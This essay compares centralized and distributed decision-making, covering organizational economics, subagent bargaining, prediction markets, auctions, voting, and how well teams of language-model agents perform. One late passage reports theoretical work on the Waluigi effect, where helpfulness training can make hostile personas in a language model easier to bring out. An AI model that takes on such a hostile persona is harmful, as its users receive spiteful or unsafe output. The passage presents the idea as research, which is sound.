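The model also treats every failure as total, although many real failures do only partial damage. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) simulates a task where the damage can vary. Agents numbered from 1 upward stand in a line in random order and must sort themselves. In the centralized version, each agent reports its number to a coordinator, who moves the agent to the matching place. In the decentralized version, random pairs of neighbors compare numbers and swap if they are in the wrong order. In both versions, an agent sometimes reports a random number by mistake.

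If agent 3 mistakenly reports to the coordinator as agent 5, the coordinator gives it place 5. The real agent 5, who reported correctly, then has to take the nearest free place, perhaps 7, displacing agent 7. When neighbors compare numbers instead, the same mistake causes at most one wrong swap, which later comparisons can undo. Over 10,000 runs at each error rate, the decentralized line ended up better sorted on average, and its results varied less. But the coordinator finished in one step, while the neighbors needed many, and longer lines needed more steps to become better sorted than the coordinator's.

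Veetil borrows an illustration from John von Neumann, who compared two ways for nerves to signal the temperature of water. In binary, 80 is 1010000, and an error in the first digit turns it into 16. If the nerves instead send one pulse per degree, they need 80 pulses rather than seven digits, but losing a pulse only changes the reading to 79.

The simulation favors the neighbors by giving them 1,000 rounds to correct their mistakes, while the coordinator hears from each agent only once. If the coordinator asked each agent three times and took the majority answer, then with a 10% error rate at least two reports would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, as in the failure model. The coordinator would be somewhat slower but make far fewer mistakes. The simulation supports only the narrower claim that a center that acts on one unchecked report can turn a small error into a large one.

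The same applies to choosing the people who decide. In Sah and Stiglitz (1986), *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, the quality of managers varies more over time when a system is more centralized. A very capable person at the top improves appointments throughout the organization, but appointments suffer just as widely when that person's successor is a poor judge.

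### Which mistakes get through

Independent checks also differ in the mistakes they catch. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organization whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level, while in a polyarchy, any member can approve a project alone.

Suppose two screeners each accept good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a good project gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, the probabilities are 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The table also includes a single screener and a majority vote of three. Its last column assumes half the projects are good and reviewing stops as soon as the result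 is certain.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Average reviews per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | 1.55 |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | 2.37 |

The two-screener rules reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other, so the best rule depends on how much a bad project loses compared with what a good one earns. If a bad project loses three times what a good one earns, requiring both screeners to approve earns 0.185 per project, where a good project earns 1. Majority rule earns 0.124, and letting either screener approve loses 0.285. If a good project instead earns ten times what a bad one loses, letting either screener approve is best.

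A majority vote of three screeners makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single screener, but it takes more than twice as many reviews. If a good project earns as much as a bad one loses, the majority vote is better than requiring both of two screeners to approve only when a review costs less than about 8% of what a good project earns. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyze this trade-off, including how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. According to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

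These rules correspond to different kinds of subagent autonomy. A right to refuse works like a hierarchy, since one subagent can stop a plan that the others like, while a right to act alone works like a polyarchy. A federation could let any workshop try a new chair, which risks only that workshop's money, and still require every workshop to approve a change to the shared brand. Calling the whole federation "distributed" would hide the difference between these two rights, which protect against opposite mistakes.

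### When the parts exaggerate

Screeners make honest mistakes. Subagents with goals of their own may also shade their reports, and a center has to decide on the basis of what they tell it. Alonso and colleagues study a company with two divisions, each facing local conditions that only its own manager can see. In terms of furniture, let θ₁ be the table width that customers near the first workshop prefer, measured from the company average, and let d₁ be the width the workshop builds. Its profit, apart from a constant, is

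−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₂ is the other workshop's width. The first term is the loss from failing to suit local customers. The second is the loss from failing to match the other workshop, which prevents them from sharing parts, and δ is how much matching matters.

Each manager gives a weight λ to their own workshop's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, with λ between 0.5 and 1. Headquarters wants the highest total profit. In the centralized company, the managers report to headquarters, which chooses both widths. In the decentralized company, they report to each other and then choose separately. Nobody can verify the reports, and headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will use them, so the Revelation Principle doesn't apply.

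A manager whose customers like wide tables exaggerates their preference because she expects headquarters to compromise. If she cares only about her own workshop and δ is 1, she wants headquarters to believe that the preference is 1.5 times as far from the average as it is. When δ is 10, headquarters compromises more, and she wants it to believe 1.9 times. If she reports to the other manager instead, the same rise in δ lowers her ideal exaggeration from 3 times to 2.1 times, because it gives him a strong reason of his own to match her. Listeners know about these incentives, so managers can credibly send only rough messages such as "somewhat wider" or "much wider", and some information is lost.

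The managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap shrinks as matching becomes more important. As a result, when λ is between 0.5 and 17/28 (about 0.61), the decentralized company does better no matter how much matching matters. At 17/28, managers care about their own workshop roughly one and a half times as much as the other. Headquarters does better only when the managers are more biased than this and matching matters enough.

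The formulas give the following losses, on a scale where 1 is the loss from always building the average table in both places.

| | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Slight bias (λ = 0.6), matching matters little (δ = 0.1) | 0.151 | 0.146 |
| Slight bias, matching matters as much as local fit (δ = 1) | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| Complete bias (λ = 1), δ = 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| Complete bias, δ = 1 | 0.460 | 0.500 |

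The managers' advantage is small and almost disappears in the second row. The biggest gap in the table favors headquarters. If the managers give both workshops equal weight, the two structures do equally well because nobody has a reason to exaggerate, so in this model a center makes no difference to subagents with the same values.

General Motors under Alfred Sloan coordinated its divisions without central orders. In 1923 Sloan set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept control of its operations. Economists used to explain such arrangements by the difficulty of getting local information to the people in charge. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) points out that communication has become much easier, but that managers' incentives to distort what they know can still be a reason to leave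 decisions to them.

The result depends heavily on headquarters being unable to commit. Human managers can't verify in advance how headquarters will use their reports, but subagents that are programs may be able to if they can inspect the center's code. That could restore the Revelation Principle and the center's advantage.

### Room to adapt at lower levels

Headquarters can also restrict its parts so tightly that the whole organization becomes less adaptable. Bennett tries to prove a general version of this. He describes systems as stacks of layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, where each layer's behavior provides the vocabulary for the layer above. A layer's policy is a set of constraints on what it does. The policy's weakness is the number of compatible ways to add further constraints, including adding none. A weaker policy leaves more options open.

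Suppose a workshop's vocabulary has just three statements, all compatible: "use oak", "sell locally" and "work at night". The policy "use oak" has a weakness of 4, because the workshop can follow it alone, with either of the other statements, or with both. The policy "use oak and sell locally" has a weakness of only 2.

Bennett's theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, says that

ε + |O| ≤ 2^w

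where w is the weakness of the lower layer's policy, |O| is the number of correct outputs for the task one layer up, and ε is that task's utility. Bennett defines utility as the greatest weakness of any correct policy for the task, minus the number of correct outputs. The proof is a count. A lower policy with weakness w supplies at most w statements to the layer above. Since anything the upper layer does is some combination of those statements, it has at most 2^w possibilities. In the example, "use oak" allows at most 16 combinations above it, while "use oak and sell locally" allows at most 4.

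The theorem follows from its definitions, but the result depends heavily on them. It assumes that vocabularies are finite and that the upper layer gets its whole vocabulary from the lower layer's policy. It also measures adaptability by counting options, whether or not they are useful. It sets only an upper limit, so loosening the lower layer doesn't guarantee that the upper layer will adapt better. The limit rises so fast with weakness that it may rarely matter. At a weakness of 30, it is already over a billion.

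Going from weak policies to autonomous subagents requires a further step. Bennett distinguishes distribution, which spreads work across many parts, from delegation, which lets adaptation happen at a lower level. He notes that a company can divide a computation among many graphics processors without giving any of them independent control. A layer can also have many options open without having goals of its own. For example, an engineer could design an adjustable chip and let a central program make all the adjustments. The theorem supports leaving slack in the lower layers, but it doesn't determine whether those layers or a central controller should use it.

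Bennett addresses subagents more directly, explaining how tight control can break up a group. He represents each part by the set of policies that work for it, and the group can act as one only if some policy is in every set. Suppose one workshop can use oak or pine and another can use pine or ash. They can share a timber order by choosing pine. If headquarters then forbids the second workshop to use pine, it can use only ash, and the two can operate only separately. In any group, an extra rule can remove the last policy that all the parts share. Bennett compares this breakup to cancer, on the view that cancer cells have lost touch with the body's collective organization and pursue their own growth, though he says this is an analogy.

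### Objecting to a plan one cannot analyze

All these models assume that subagents can at least describe the same plans. Ngo's main argument for autonomy concerns cases where they can't. One subagent might produce a clever, complicated plan using concepts that another doesn't have. Ngo wants the second to be able to say that it can't find the flaw in the plan's own terms, but that its experience suggests the plan will fail. The foreman is in this position if headquarters shows him a chemical analysis of the glue that he can't dispute, but he knows from experience how bad glue smells.

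A center could try to prevent such standoffs by translating everyone's knowledge into one set of concepts. Ngo thinks this takes a lot of effort and tends to lose information. He compares it to merging political factions, where the new party usually ignores some things the old ones cared about. If headquarters' form has boxes only for strength, price and drying time, the people who decide never learn about the smell. Ngo grants that an agent good enough at planning could do without the foreman. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays moves that violate chess principles because it has calculated that they work. But few real decisions are as easy to calculate as a chess position, and he notes that even Stockfish is vulnerable to engines based on neural networks.

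Wyeth agrees that an agent may want several incompatible models of the world, but doesn't think the models should compete. He suspects that a well-designed agent could store and use them all without giving any of them its own goals, and so get the robustness without the price of anarchy. He thinks people settle for subagents partly because emergence is an elegant and mysterious idea, and that with more design work, most subagents would become ordinary components.

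Wyeth also questions the evidence from biology. Ngo has cited animal cells as subagents, but Wyeth attributes their small size to geometry. As a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so it eventually can't exchange food and waste quickly enough. Bodies would therefore need many cells even if robustness didn't matter.

Wyeth's evidence from machine learning is mixed. He argues that the best systems don't look like coalitions and that "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few specialized parts of a network, don't seem worthwhile. Many leading models now use that design, which weakens his second claim. But developers train the experts in such a model together toward one objective, so their success doesn't show that subagents need their own goals. If anything, it fits his picture of many specialists in one agent.

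A single agent can also use an objection it doesn't understand. Suppose a plan gains 1 if it works and loses 3 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below 25%. Headquarters has recorded the foreman's objections, and 40% of the plans he objected to failed. If the new plan resembles those, its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and headquarters should cancel it. Headquarters can do this without a theory of smells and without giving the foreman a veto. Wyeth is therefore right that using different concepts doesn't by itself require autonomous subagents.

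The foreman's record of past complaints is less help in a new kind of situation, which is where robustness matters most. Headquarters has to judge whether the record is relevant, using the same concepts that led it to like the plan. If those concepts are wrong, it may explain the objection away. A veto stops the plan even when headquarters is sure the foreman is mistaken. But it also stops good plans when he is mistaken, and he may understand a new situation no better than anyone else.

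Wyeth has since moved some way toward Ngo on the underlying theory. He now doubts that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, because it works best when one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and an agent inside a complicated world may have no true hypothesis. He sees Bayesian learning as one of several ways to combine experts' advice, and sees advantages in methods whose experts have opinions about only some questions. He remains unconvinced that the experts need to be a coalition.

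Ngo's argument is strongest when a center can't reliably tell that its own concepts have failed and a wrong action would be much worse than a missed opportunity. Subagents should then have a right to refuse, for the same reason that both screeners should have to approve a project when bad projects do great harm. That doesn't justify letting the foreman set the firm's prices too. Where mistakes are frequent but minor, headquarters can record objections, learn whose to trust, and make the decisions itself.

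## Ways for autonomous subagents to decide together

Subagents that can refuse a plan still need a way to agree on one. Ngo proposes that they bargain over a procedure for making decisions rather than over what to do in every possible situation, because they can apply a procedure to problems that none of them foresaw. For example, two workshops can't foresee all of next year's orders, but they can agree today that one will always choose the timber and the other will always set the delivery dates.

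He compares four things that subagents could agree on:

| Agreement | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy, with an action for every situation | Can reach the Pareto frontier | Gives no guidance on situations missing from the list |
| A single utility function | Makes the group's choices consistent | Inflexible, and offers no way to find out what the members want |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can actually carry it out | Members may gain by lying, and outsiders find the group hard to predict |
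| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible and practical, and members do best by following it honestly | Hard to design, and the group is still hard to predict |

Simple procedures include giving each subagent its own type of decision, picking a subagent at random to make each decision, voting between two options, and letting one subagent choose who decides. A group that votes is harder to predict than a utility maximizer, which does whatever it believes will serve its goals, because a voting rule has no goals or beliefs of its own. Ngo suggests that subagents could choose between procedures using the bargaining solutions that economists apply to outcomes, such as Nash's, but he knows of little work on this.

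### Cut and choose

Ngo's simplest example is the old way of sharing a cake, in which Alice cuts it into two pieces and Bob chooses one. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 6 and the vanilla half at 4, while Bob values them at 3 and 7. If Alice cuts honestly, one piece is five-sixths of the chocolate and the other is the rest of the cake, so each is worth 5 to her. Bob takes the second piece, which is worth 7.5 to him.

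Bob has no reason to lie, because he can only take the piece he prefers. Alice is sure of getting 5, whatever Bob likes, if she values the two pieces equally. If she values one more, he may take it.

Honesty is Alice's safest choice, but she can sometimes do better. If she knows Bob's tastes, she can offer him slightly more than five-sevenths of the vanilla, which is worth just over 5 to him. He takes it, and she keeps a piece worth about 7.1 to her. But if she is wrong and Bob likes both flavors equally, he takes the other piece and leaves her with 2.9. So cut-and-choose is fully incentive-compatible for the chooser, but for the cutter only when she knows too little about the chooser's tastes to risk exploiting them.

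Most joint decisions are more complicated than cutting a cake. The subagents may disagree about what is true, what to do, and what counts as a good result. Ngo proposes a separate mechanism for each disagreement.

### A market for beliefs

A common way to combine predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This rewards predictors for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose headquarters says a glue has a 5% chance of failing and the foreman believes the chance is 20%. If their answers count equally, he can move the average to 20% by claiming 35%.

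Ngo prefers a prediction market. A share might pay $1 if the glue fails this winter and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as the group's probability of failure. If the price is 5 cents and the foreman puts the probability at 20%, he expects to gain 15 cents per share, and his purchases push the price up. If he is wrong, he loses money and has less influence on later prices. Subagents can specialize in the questions they understand best. They can also profit by correcting contradictory prices. If "the glue fails in the northern workshop" costs 10 cents and "the glue fails somewhere" costs 7, a trader can sell the first share and buy the second. She keeps 3 cents and can't lose, because whenever she has to pay out a dollar, she also receives one.

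Garrabrant induction, named after Scott Garrabrant, extends this idea to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. In *Logical Induction* (2016), a market sets a daily price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a logical language, while a separate process gradually proves some of the sentences. The traders are programs that place buy and sell orders in response to the day's prices. Roughly, the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient program can make unlimited profits by trading on them while risking only a limited amount.

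For example, suppose the market price stays at 20 cents for shares that pay $1 if some remote decimal digit of pi is a 7. If no efficient program can predict these digits and about a tenth of them are 7s, a trader who sells one share a day gains about 10 cents on each. The prices can meet the criterion only if this profit eventually disappears. The main theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion for any such process of proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the calculation will be fast or that the early prices will be good.

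Markets work less well when traders care about how the group uses the prices. Suppose the federation will buy the glue only if a failure share costs 10 cents or less, and one workshop would gain $1,000 from the purchase. The true chance of failure is 20%. The workshop can hold the price down by selling 500 shares at 10 cents, which costs it $50 on average. Other traders could profit by buying those shares, but only if they have the money and know that the price is too low.

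### An auction for actions

Ngo suggests that subagents choose actions by bidding for control of everything a plan needs, rather than by trading in the same kind of market. A trader who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen needs every part to go right. If the bed plan gets the timber and the chair plan gets the delivery van, the workshop sells neither beds nor chairs, so one plan has to get both the timber and the van.

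*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes a series of decisions by auction. The bidders are hypotheses, each a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and collects the reward that follows.

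Suppose two rules each start with 1.0. One recommends cheap glue and predicts a reward of 0.8, but the true reward is 0.5. The other recommends the usual glue and correctly predicts 0.6.

1. The cheap-glue rule bids 0.8, wins, and collects 0.5, which leaves it with 0.7.
2. It can now bid only 0.7. It wins again, collects 0.5, and has 0.5 left.
3. It bids 0.5 and loses to the usual-glue rule, which pays 0.6 and collects 0.6.

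Every rule also gets a small allowance each round, so that a good rule with bad luck can eventually win another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero on average, but each rule's combined allowances grow without limit over time. The agent therefore keeps testing rules that promise more than it expects to get, and it can keep rejecting one forever only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

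The auction can handle choices that are awkward for standard decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can take either a sure 0.6 or the value of a binary digit of pi too remote for any computer to find. Standard theory assumes that the agent knows all mathematical facts, so it can only recommend working out the digit. In the auction, a rule that promises 1 from such digits loses about 0.5 per test, while a rule that promises 0.6 from the sure option always delivers that amount. Over many such choices, the agent learns to take the 0.6.

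Another example is an offer that depends on the agent's own decision. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew in advance which option it would choose would want to choose the other option. The auction avoids this contradiction because it learns only from rewards that the agent actually receives. The second option gives 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent settles on the first.

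Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that two such agents playing a game against each other can learn to cooperate. The two price-cutting workshops could learn to keep their prices high and earn close to 3 each, even though either would gain in any single round by cutting. But the theorem covers almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee alone, so the workshops could instead end up earning barely more than 1.

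The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent learns to maximize the reward from its current decision without considering later ones. It therefore prefers a plan that earns 0.5 now to one that earns 0.2 now and makes 0.9 possible next year, unless it treats both years as one decision.

A rational subagent won't bid more than the reward it expects, as Ngo argues, but it may bid less. Suppose one subagent expects 0.9 from its plan and thinks its rival will bid 0.5. It has reason to bid 0.51 and keep the difference. If the rival then bids 0.6, the worse plan wins. Underbidding doesn't undermine the theorem, which covers very large collections of rules, including ones that promise accurately. It matters more when a handful of subagents watch each other. In a single auction, charging the winner the second-highest bid would remove the incentive to bid low.

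### A lottery for values

Someone also has to decide how large the reward was. If one subagent cares about profit and another about craftsmanship, no later event will show which was right, so a bet can't settle their disagreement. Ngo suggests that they vote by random ballot, in which each subagent names an option and one ballot, drawn at random, decides. Without side deals, voters do best by naming their real favorite, because a ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then it alone determines the result.

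*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a similar vote for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. In the paper's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Thirty also care about vertebrates but not clams, so they want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and want the curry, and twenty will accept anything without pork.

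The delegates bargain before they vote. Most of them strongly object to the pie and some to the linguine, but nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, even though few delegates rank it first.

We can see why bargaining helps by giving 70 ballots to profit and 30 to craftsmanship:

| Value to | Cheap chairs | Carved chairs | Solid plain chairs |
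|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Craftsmanship | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Under majority rule, profit gets cheap chairs and has no reason to bargain. Under random ballot, if everyone votes for their favorite, profit expects 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 and craftsmanship expects 3.4. If 30 profit voters instead pair up with the 30 craftsmanship voters and each pair switches to plain chairs, the chance of cheap chairs falls to 40% and the chance of plain chairs rises to 60%. Profit then expects 7.2 and craftsmanship 4.0, so both gain. Ngo thinks that repeated deals like this would build up a hierarchy of coalitions.

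But bargaining also rewards threats, as Ngo points out. Suppose craftsmanship threatens to cast its 30 ballots for giving carved chairs away, which is worth −20 to profit and 8 to craftsmanship. Profit would then expect only 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3, so it would rather accept carved chairs for certain, which are worth 1 to it. The threat is fairly believable because carrying it out would lower craftsmanship's own expected value only from 3.4 to 3.1.

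Newberry and Ord worry instead that the draw might select an option almost nobody supports. They suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. This works for imaginary delegates, who don't know about the trick, but real subagents would eventually notice that the majority always wins, and the majority would stop making concessions.

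They also argue that some versions of a parliament could choose compromises that would not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose profit and craftsmanship have 50 ballots each and the only compromise is worth 4.5 to each. No weighted sum would rank it above both cheap and carved chairs. But the lottery between cheap and carved chairs is worth 5 to each side, so delegates who maximize expected value would refuse the compromise too. Delegates would accept it only if they disliked gambling itself.

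A parliament that votes on each decision separately can make a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. Voting on all the decisions at once would solve this, but it would require the full policy that Ngo wants to avoid. When the group is dividing money, it may not need a lottery. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them.

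### The link with active inference

Ngo arrived at this combination of market, auction and vote while trying to improve active inference, the theory in which goals are predictions a brain acts to make true. The theory describes the brain as a stack of layers. The lowest layer predicts sensory input, and each higher layer predicts the one below it in more abstract terms. When a prediction fails, the error travels upward, but expectations from higher layers also shape what the lower layers detect. For example, a person looking at a page of black blotches may suddenly see a dog after someone tells her that one is there.

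When someone reaches for a cup, her brain predicts that her hand will be on the cup and holds that prediction fixed until her muscles make it true. A goal is therefore a probability distribution that assigns high probabilities to desired outcomes. If we treat the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its utility and set aside the value of gaining information, the agent maximizes expected utility.

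Ngo objects that the theory ignores strategic conflict inside an agent, so its confidence-weighted averages encourage subagents to exaggerate. The theory also selects plans by minimizing expected free energy. Ngo says he is confused about how this works, but he suspects it rewards subagents for overstating the value of their plans. He would replace these steps with markets, auctions and votes.

His coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximizers that bargained over a decision procedure would often arrive at something like this modified version of active inference. The group's beliefs would be the market's prices, and its goals would be the results of the vote.

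Nobody has proved this hypothesis. Ngo's main evidence is Critch's result that people with different beliefs should bet their influence on their predictions. That supports something like a market for beliefs, but not an auction or a random ballot. Bargainers who could foresee threats would also have good reason to reject a voting method that rewards threats.

One commenter questioned whether the agent needs to consist of subagents at all, since a single agent could choose to listen to several others and act as their coalition would want. The commenter also suggested replacing the vote with a second market. In one version of decision theory, each event has a probability and a second number, which the commenter calls its "shouldness", and the event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability. If a bed order has a probability of 0.2 and a shouldness of 0.3, its expected utility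 is 1.5. Subagents could bet on both numbers, but only the coalition's own eventual opinion could settle the bets on shouldness, which makes the scheme somewhat circular.

### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give part of this program a mathematical form. They treat each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, as active inference does, and take the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the agent's utility. Adding up the members' utilities with weights and converting the result back into probabilities gives

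P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where P₁(o) is the first member's probability for outcome o, the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric average. If any member with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the group, which amounts to a veto.

A member gains from joining if the group's distribution gives it a higher expected utility than its own distribution does. Consider a film lover and a swimmer with equal weights who share their evenings. For the cinema, the geometric average is √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, and the same is true for swimming. Staying home remains at 0.899. Dividing by the total of 0.919 gives the third row:

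| | Home | Cinema | Swimming | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film lover alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Swimmer alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Geometric average | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 for each |
| Ordinary average | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 for each |

With the geometric average, both gain because the group concentrates on the outcome they both consider most likely. Lee and colleagues prove that such unanimous gains are possible whenever there are at least three outcomes. With only two, the group's probability always falls between those of two members who differ, so at least one of them loses. If one gives home a 60% chance and the other 80%, the geometric average is 71%, so the first gains 0.04 and the second loses 0.12.

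They also prove that an ordinary weighted average never makes some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. Such an average is the same as picking a member at random and following that member's distribution, as random-ballot voting does without bargaining. So in Ngo's voting scheme, any gain for everyone must come from deals the subagents make before the draw.

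The measure of welfare explains much of the result. By that measure, the film lover would do best to stay home every night, with an expected utility of −0.11. The film lover gains from joining the swimmer only because, when alone, it picks outcomes at random from its own distribution instead of always taking the best one. An agent that maximized the same utility would gain nothing from the group. If the film lover's 10% meant that it wanted to see a film one evening in ten, then going only one evening in ninety would be a loss, but under the theory it is a gain.

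The measure also treats an agent's expectations as its preferences. This suits language models in one respect, because their basic training increases the log probability they assign to the training text. But an agent can expect something it doesn't want, such as rain when it would prefer sunshine.

The theory also doesn't ensure honesty. If the film lover falsely reports a one-in-a-million probability for swimming and moves the rest of that probability to staying home, its true expected utility rises from −0.20 to −0.13. Geometric averaging can benefit a group's members when the group already knows their distributions, but it isn't an incentive-compatible way to learn them.

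Other theorems show that if a member splits into subagents whose geometric average matches the original, the group's distribution stays the same, but the new subagents may lose from membership even when the original member gained. Almost any distribution can also arise from any number of different subagents, so finding a mathematical decomposition of a network doesn't show that those subagents do anything inside it. Some sets of members can't all gain under any choice of positive weights.

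Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make hostile behavior easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the spiteful rival of Luigi, a friendly video game character.) Suppose a model's behavior is a geometric average of several personas, and a developer increases the helpful persona's weight while keeping the overall behavior almost the same. To offset this increase, either personas similar to the helpful one must lose weight or a persona opposed to it must gain weight.

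Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad behavior more than strengthening the helpful one. The advantage comes from an extra direction to adjust the model in, and the comparison leaves out any drawbacks of bringing out the hostile persona. Both results are theorems about small changes in a probability model, not experiments on a trained one. They present the results as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that the personas correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

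### Trust and procedural values

Wei Dai's autonomous agents with identical values seem to need none of these mechanisms, but Ngo pointed out that they may not know their values are identical. Suppose an agent can use its resources to produce 10 units of what it values, or hand them to another agent that could produce 15 units of what that agent values. If the other agent wants something else, the first gets nothing. The first agent gains by handing over its resources only if it is more than two-thirds sure that they share values. At 60%, it expects 0.6 × 15 = 9 units from handing them over, so it keeps them. If their values are in fact the same, both lose 5 units.

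Ngo compared this to a dictatorship that survives although every citizen hates the dictator. Dai objected that such citizens don't share values in his sense, because each would prefer that others take the risk of rebelling. Ngo agreed that the example was imperfect, but maintained that even citizens with identical selfless values could remain stuck for a while if none of them knew what the others would do.

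Ngo thinks procedural values, which concern how to treat others, can fill this gap. In the resource example, the first agent could ask whether the other shares its values. If every agent with different values would lie, the answer is useless. But if four-fifths of them would admit the difference, a "yes" raises the first agent's confidence from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%. It then hands over its resources, because it now expects about 13 units from doing so. Not all shared procedural values help. Ngo mentions honor cultures, whose members often saw unfamiliar forms of cooperation as weakness.

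Procedural values can also support trust between agents who want different things. Ngo's example is the honesty box in a small town, where a seller leaves goods unattended and trusts buyers to pay. Dai answered that ordinary game theory already explains this. If a thief would gain $5 but has a 2% chance of being seen and losing $1,000 worth of reputation, stealing costs $20 on average. Dai accepted that people can't calculate the best strategy every time and may rely on habits of honesty. This could explain why they wouldn't steal even if everyone else in town were away. But he doubted that such habits matter much when the stakes are very large.

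Ngo thinks groups instill these values in their members, much as reinforcement learning instills behavior in an AI. He doesn't think "stored" is the right word, because people don't work the values out from their own goals and save them for later. He therefore sees the honest buyer in an empty town as a sign that game theory, which derives each member's strategy from that member's own goals, is the wrong framework for studying groups.

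Ngo gives the more plausible account of where honest habits come from, but it doesn't answer Dai's doubt about large stakes. An agent that has learned honesty in many small dealings might still lie when one lie would gain it a fortune, and neither Ngo nor Dai offers evidence from such a case.

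## Central and distributed control in teams of AI agents

Developers often build AI systems from several language-model agents, each with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. These teams are easier to experiment on than companies or minds, because a researcher can change which agents report to which while keeping the model and the task the same.

### Single agents and four kinds of team

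Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks what they return, and can give them more work for up to five rounds.
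- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents message each other.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 180 combinations of nine models, five arrangements (including the single agent) and four sets of tasks. A later version added two more sets of tasks, bringing the total to 260 combinations. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements used the same tools and task instructions. The table gives the single agent's average success rate, then each team's gain or loss as a percentage of that rate.

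| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

In the sixth set, of command-line tasks, independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19.2% worse. Across all six sets, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

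The run records suggest that the results vary so much because tasks differ in how well they divide among agents. To assess a company merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while others study the company's filings and operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a single agent three short steps. When a centralized team split one such job among three agents, the first researched a recipe that takes no time to look up and the second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

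Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). But the centralized teams seem to have used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, since they succeeded about as often overall with about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain on financial analysis, and it makes their losses on other tasks look worse.

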